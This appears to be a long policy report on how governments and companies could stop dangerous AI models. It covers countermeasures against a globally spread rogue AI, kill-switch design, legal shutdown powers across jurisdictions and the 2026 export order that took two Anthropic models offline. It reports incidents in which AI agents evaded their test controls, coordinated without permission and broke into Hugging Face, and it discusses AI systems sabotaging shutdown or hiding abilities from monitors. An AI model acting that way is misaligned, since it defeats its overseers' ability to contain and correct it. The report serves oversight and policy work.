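Even then, nobody knows how much the pulse would damage the AI, because buildings block much of it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. People would lose electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable.

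A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has no central off switch. It has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. The United States would need help from companies in many countries, and a capable AI might find routes they missed. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and it would disrupt finance, public safety and traffic control.

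The last option is to release specialised AI software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and remove copies of the rogue AI. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computers. However, a hunter that people can reliably restrain may be too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative and could themselves get out of control.

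Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread globally, which makes prevention essential, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. The study is preliminary and covers extreme cases. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so it is poor evidence against them. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

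*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers more of the range between a single data centre and the whole world. It distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI works against its operators. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers that separate the systems and then reset quickly. Stock exchanges already use such breakers to halt trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, it recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

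Gruetzemacher also sorts measures into three levels of severity. Those at the lowest level affect no more than one data centre. The middle level includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, probably disrupting food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve this for an imminent loss of human control over the world, and generally wouldn't let an automatic system trigger it, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

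Distinguishing accidents from hostile systems is useful for planning but could be hard in the first hours of an incident. OpenAI's agents got around their controls and coordinated without permission, yet they were trying to do well in a test. Responders who classed that as an accident might have restarted the agents too soon. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection and verification, although the choice of response depends on both.

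### What has to be ready beforehand

According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), before officials order a shutdown they may have to work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In the invented Corvane case, an official noticed at hour 70 that the order had missed two copies of the model. An inventory of every running copy, with its location, the people able to stop it and the services that depended on it, would have shown this at the start.

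Someone also needs the authority to stop a dangerous model. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because stopping a system hurts a company's operations and competitive position. A company can partly correct for this by letting any engineer on duty stop a run, promising not to punish false alarms, and requiring a more senior person to approve the restart. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop and restart a run.

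Officials also need practice. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the President's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that the international response depended heavily on identifying who or what was behind the attack. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies at generative AI services in September 2025. Rehearsing the steps in such a guide would show whether its telephone numbers are still correct.

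McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. They could switch to another provider, but if all eleven million Corvane users did so in the same hour, its competitors might not have enough chips to serve them. Providers could agree in advance to give hospitals and utilities priority. Some services also need a way to manage without AI. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, staff can read the notes themselves, but if it uses one to schedule operations, they need a recent copy of the schedule that they can open without the model.

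Restarting a system too soon can undo its containment. OpenAI resumed hacking tests soon after it rebuilt a compromised server in July, and four days later its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" while operators look for the cause of the problem.

After the breach, OpenAI required better isolation for work that runs untrusted code. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November it had extended monitoring to most uses of its models because the incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain them.

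### Technical objections to mandatory shutdown mechanisms

A hostile state that took control of a shutdown mechanism could stop thousands of businesses at once. This is a weak objection to requiring providers to be able to stop their own models, because they already have such controls and need to protect them anyway. It is a stronger objection to switches that outsiders would operate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a signal from the authorities every minute.

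Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 144 million signals a day, so if one in a million failed to arrive, there would be 144 accidental chip stops a day across the data centre. Designers could make each chip stop only after missing two signals in a row, which would almost eliminate accidental stops if the failures were independent. But an outage at the office that sent the signals would still stop every chip.

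Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the AI. This makes sense if the AI is the attacker, but it would help a human attacker who wanted to cause an outage. Governments could limit the damage by giving each region its own mechanism and requiring several people to approve an order. They could also make chips wait hours before stopping, though that would make the mechanism less useful in an emergency.

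An outage may also do more harm than the model. Suppose officials estimate a 2 percent chance, over the next day, of an attack that would cost $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $20 million. Suspending the model would not be worthwhile if it cost customers $50 million. But if removing the model's agent tools would prevent 80 percent of the expected loss, or $16 million, and cost customers only $5 million, it would be worth doing. The objection is therefore a good reason to require a range of controls instead of a single switch. Officials will rarely have such precise figures, especially when people could die either way. Fallback services can also reduce the harm of an outage, and Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know that society can cope with it.

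The most common objection to a kill switch is that it would not stop every copy of a model. A British mechanism, for example, could block a service in Britain but could not stop a model running in the United States. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Chip licences would work only if every country that could make or buy advanced chips took part, and they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

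Shutdown controls can be useful even if they miss some copies of a model. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by several months, so controls on hosted models would cover the first models with a new ability while defenders prepared for it. They would also have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which ran on OpenAI's own systems.

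## Who has the legal power to restrict, withdraw or shut down a model?

OpenAI paused its own research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But if a company refused to stop a model, officials would need the legal power to order it to, which few governments have. The European Union's AI Act includes this power, and Chinese regulators can suspend services that break their rules. American and British officials would have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as controlling exports or dealing with floods.

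### European Union: from dialogue to recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request mitigation, such as stronger safeguards against a particular kind of misuse, and compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.

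The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides have reasons to prefer this, since the provider gets a say in the remedy and the Commission doesn't have to defend a withdrawal in court. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission can skip it in an urgent case.

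The evidence required depends on the measure. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office carries out that evaluation under the Commission's Article 92 powers, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". But EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unwise to withdraw a model without an evaluation.

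A provider that ignores a request risks a European Commission fine under *Article 101* of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. It equals about 11 days of sales, so a very profitable company might consider paying the fine instead of complying. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to put growing pressure on a company that won't comply, but it lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose.

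Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days and up to 50 pages for its response. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read most of the confidential ones. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

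### The faster route and the objection to it

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

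CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this power when it was still in draft. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argues that EU law allows such orders against AI systems (finished products) but not against the general-purpose models they are built on. It also objects that the draft gave providers no right to be heard, and that an order might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

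The first objection is serious because the Commission wrote this regulation to fill in the details of a law that Parliament and the member states had passed, and it cannot use such a regulation to give itself new powers. In competition law and in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the legislators themselves granted the power to order interim measures. The Commission could answer that the legislators had already let it restrict a model under Article 93 and that the regulation only added a procedure for emergencies, but a court may have to decide whether that is right.

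The objection about the right to be heard is weaker. *Article 94* of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product-safety rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before a decision, but in an emergency an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. CCIA Europe is right about open-source models, though, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

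### How far the EU's powers reach

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available" a model as supplying it on the EU market in the course of business, even for free. The Commission can therefore tell an American company to stop offering a model in the EU, and its fines take account of the company's worldwide sales.

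The Commission has much less influence over a developer that has no European sales and posts its weights on a foreign website. Article 93 is also directed at providers, so it does not let the Commission order a download site to remove a model or a cloud company to stop running it.

The AI Act exempts research, which makes the incidents of summer 2026 a difficult first case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the incidents fall outside the Commission's authority because they began in tests. The other view is that a company that fails to contain a test has not assessed its risks properly. This view seems fair for a model that is also on sale in Europe. But even if the Commission wins the argument, withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from testing it in California.

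### Has the Commission used Article 93?

On 11 September 2026, the day researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about such incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who reported the exchange, writes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

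Since then the Commission has mostly asked questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Its questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and what they made of reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

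According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So by then the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 against OpenAI or Anthropic. Formal proceedings would lead towards a fine and would not by themselves restrict a model.

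In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to take every available step, up to removal from the market. The Commission's caution is easier to defend than the letter suggests, because its evaluation unit is small and companies would take later requests less seriously if it lost its first court case. Still, five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not announced whether OpenAI broke the law.

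Italy's data protection authority has acted much faster. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. Privacy regulators across the EU have the same power, but they can use it only for breaches of privacy law, so they could not restrict a model just for being excellent at hacking.

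### United States: laws written for other purposes

Congress has never passed a law that lets an official withdraw an AI model because it is dangerous. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes AI as governed by state laws and general-purpose statutes. Several of these statutes could apply to some models in some circumstances.

| Law | What officials might do | Main limit |
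|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require a licence before foreigners get access to a model | Does not forbid use by Americans |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Freeze a foreign developer's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Executive Order 13873 (2019) | Ban dealings in technology from foreign adversaries such as China | Does not reach American developers |
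| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | Close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one | Untested on data centres |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make a company put government orders first | Designed to increase production |
| Procurement laws | Keep a model out of government systems and contractors' work | Everyone else can keep using it |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Stop an unfair or deceptive practice | Usually takes months or years |

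Export law is the only one of these powers the government has used to take a frontier model offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. A company that could reliably identify Americans could have kept serving them.

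Sanctions would work best against a foreign developer. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, about ten weeks later, from updating it. The department could try to ban a Chinese model from American cloud services in the same way. The emergency sanctions law is less certain to work, because it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials too.

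The Federal Trade Commission has occasionally had companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures without proper consent. The deletion was close to a recall, but the company had agreed to it, and the case concerned deception about photos. To order the deletion of a model that had helped criminals attack a power grid, the agency would need to show that the model's provider had treated consumers unfairly or misled them.

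None of these laws clearly applies to a dangerous American model that its developer wants to keep running for American customers. The president could declare an emergency and invoke one of them, but the company would have a good chance of persuading a judge that Congress had not authorised the action.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA,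 could revise the definitions of both the company and the system.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
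- a system hides an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage records, and notify users where it could. DHS would then verify the shutdown, for example by inspecting the site.

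The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so the largest developers could lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down. But the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and violating a court order is riskier than paying the agency's fine.

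The definition of loss of control is very broad. It would cover an agent that misunderstood its instructions and booked the wrong flights, because the agent would be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Orders must be proportionate, which would prevent a shutdown over such a minor error, but a secretary who wanted to put pressure on a company could probably find an incident to cite.

In other respects the definition is too narrow, because DHS could act only after an incident had occurred. In the invented Corvane case, three accounts had obtained working attacks on water pumps, but nobody had used them and the model had not escaped anyone's control. DHS would have had to wait for deaths or heavy damage. The bill asks DHS to consider requiring companies to have milder controls for a "credible risk", but it would not let DHS order their use at that stage.

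The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, although the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. DHS could argue that the breach stopped counting as a test once the agents broke into somebody else's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

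### The bill in the last weeks of this Congress

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill lapses and somebody has to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override his veto.

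Supporters of the bill think officials need clear authority before the next emergency. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Moran says AI should keep advancing and presents the bill as compatible with that. The bill could also benefit companies, because an order under it would have a stated trigger, a deadline for reconsideration and a way to challenge it in court, which is more than a company gets when the government improvises with export law.

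Opponents can argue that a shutdown would harm customers, a problem that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses that build their operations on one model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could move to an earlier version. A harder objection is that a future secretary could misuse the power. A federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and under this bill a company might be offline for weeks before a court ruled.

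Disagreement over state law is a further obstacle. The rival FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace state ones, but opposes barring states from requiring more. Lori Trahan, one of the rival bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. The dispute could easily delay a vote on whether DHS should be able to stop a model, even though it isn't about that power.

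### United Kingdom: emergency law and privacy law

The minister in the Corvane case could order a company to disable part of its model, but no British minister has a standing power to do that. AISI can only advise, and the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations can prohibit particular activities, which could presumably include running a named model. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it would probably be reluctant to use them against a software company.

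Regulators have narrower powers. The privacy regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service that breaks that law. The law covers some chatbots, but it deals with illegal content and harm to children, so it would not help much against a model that finds software flaws.

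A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The G20 could take years to agree on them. In the meantime, Britain could legislate for services offered in Britain without weakening its case abroad. It would probably negotiate more credibly if it had already accepted the rules it was proposing.

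### China: suspension on a regulator's order

Chinese regulators have to meet far fewer conditions than the Commission before they can stop an AI service offered to the public. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, they can warn a provider that violates them and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have network operators block a foreign service that does not comply.

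Chinese regulators use these powers on a large scale. In the first stage of a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that lacked the required registration or could make fake nude images. Most of these were small products, so the campaign is weak evidence about how officials would treat a leading model that thousands of Chinese companies rely on.

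China's Cybersecurity Law gives authorities a broader emergency power. With approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet, they can restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public security. This could help isolate a runaway agent, but it would also cut off everyone else in the area.

A provider can ask for an administrative review or sue, but the suspension normally continues in the meantime. Courts answer to the Communist Party, so a provider has little chance of winning a politically important case.

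China's generative AI rules leave out models that a company uses only internally, but that may change. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). A law that covered the whole life cycle would give officials powers over training and internal testing.

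### Requests without legal force

Governments can also ask companies to restrict their work voluntarily. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, bank transfers and state secrets safe. Any further work was to go through a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

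OpenAI and Anthropic answered in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

An agency can make such a request in an afternoon, without showing evidence or meeting a legal test. The companies have reasons to comply, because the government buys their models, decides which of them count as "covered" and can send an export letter. In September neither company objected when the White House asked them to keep new models from AISI. Their December statement shows that they don't always comply fully, at least once a request has become public.

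The NSA has a reasonable concern, since a published method for breaking a common code could expose data that people cannot quickly protect again. But the NSA is also a spy agency, and it might want to use a weakness before anyone fixes it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is persuasive about research on stronger codes, but less so about publishing a working attack before a replacement is ready.

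If the companies refused outright, the government's legal position would be uncertain. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued because the rule kept him from publishing his code. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the rule violated free speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before they did. The case therefore ended without a binding ruling on whether officials can stop someone from publishing code, and model weights raise much the same question.

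### How the powers compare

The speeds in the table are estimates of how soon officials could issue an order once they had the evidence they needed.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Standard of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk | European Commission | Weeks to months | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation, "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | EU courts |
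| EU, interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage | European Commission | Days | Prima facie breach of the act | EU courts, which may also have to rule on the power itself |
| US export letter | Security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | Same day | The department's own judgement | Very limited court review |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Days | A finding that an incident has occurred | DHS within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
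| UK emergency regulations | Threat of serious damage | Senior ministers | Hours to days | Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent | Courts, and a vote in Parliament within seven days |
| China, service suspension | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Hours to days | The regulator's own finding | Administrative review or court |
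| Informal request | Anything | Whoever asks | Same day | None | None needed, because the company can refuse |

Most of these powers apply to models that a company supplies to others, so they wouldn't cover a model that only its developer uses. An export letter could stop a developer's foreign employees from using an internal model, which would disrupt most AI companies, but American staff could keep using it. British ministers could ban internal use by emergency regulation, but the models that got out of tests in 2026 belonged to companies in California.

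## What happened when the United States ordered two models offline in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two AI models, and within five hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer worldwide. The department had for years used such letters to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China.

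### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. When a Fable 5 user asked about hacking or biology, Anthropic's system passed the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

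Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons beyond its dispute with the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

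Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model that got past some of its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the flaw, but also said the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

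The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and decided the evidence was sufficient, according to Digital Today. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, and that the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the flaw was limited. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

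Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the letter. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

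### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Only citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic knew where many of its users were, but had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

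Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 50 million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable 5 and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have given 50,000 people access without a licence, after a written warning about criminal penalties. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

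If the danger was the flaw Amazon had found, the order was a poor response to it. The order did not prohibit an American criminal from using Fable 5, but it did prohibit a Canadian hospital from doing so. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and offered only to chosen partners, and a way past Fable 5's safeguards hardly explains why.

The order makes more sense if officials wanted to keep foreigners away from the underlying model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that this was the motive, and that officials feared China could copy the model through distillation. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report relies on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

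The harm to most customers was probably modest, because they had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost more, as did Britain's AISI, which was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Officials exempted vetted organisations two weeks later, and could have limited the damage by doing so from the start.

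### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that this flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

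A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the model's full hacking abilities. The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was available. The official says Anthropic claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

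Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described a much smaller problem. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

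In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. The company gave the same task to at least eight other models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Little of the evidence is public. Amazon's report does not appear to be public, and the government has not published the NSA's review. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not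 published its own assessment.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. The company named the models it had tested, and the government has offered no technical findings in reply. But those tests can't show what else the method might have unlocked. Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, but unlike Fable 5, it has no Mythos-level hacking ability behind its safeguards. Anthropic says the method did not unlock that ability, and administration officials say it did. CAISI could have tried the method on harder tasks and published the result without the method.

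The alleged refusal may be partly a matter of interpretation. Amodei evidently argued that the flaw was minor, and officials who had set a 90-minute deadline could easily have taken that as a refusal.

### Eighteen days to lift the order

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended without agreement two days later. Lutnick had imposed the requirement "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence, but set no public conditions for lifting the order. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can provide such safeguards.

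On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations the government had vetted, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the order.

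Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials took about a day to go from Jassy's warning to a shutdown, and 18 days to lift the order.

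To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier is a sensible fix if officials feared that the method would unlock Fable 5's stronger abilities, but if they feared the flaws and demonstration that Amazon's researchers had already obtained, it probably achieved very little, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refused the request.

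Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these commitments partly as an extension of existing work. They may well be useful, but they go far beyond fixing the flaw, and Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain while its two best models were offline. If the government had published its conditions for lifting the order, it would have been easier to see which concessions were necessary.

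With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

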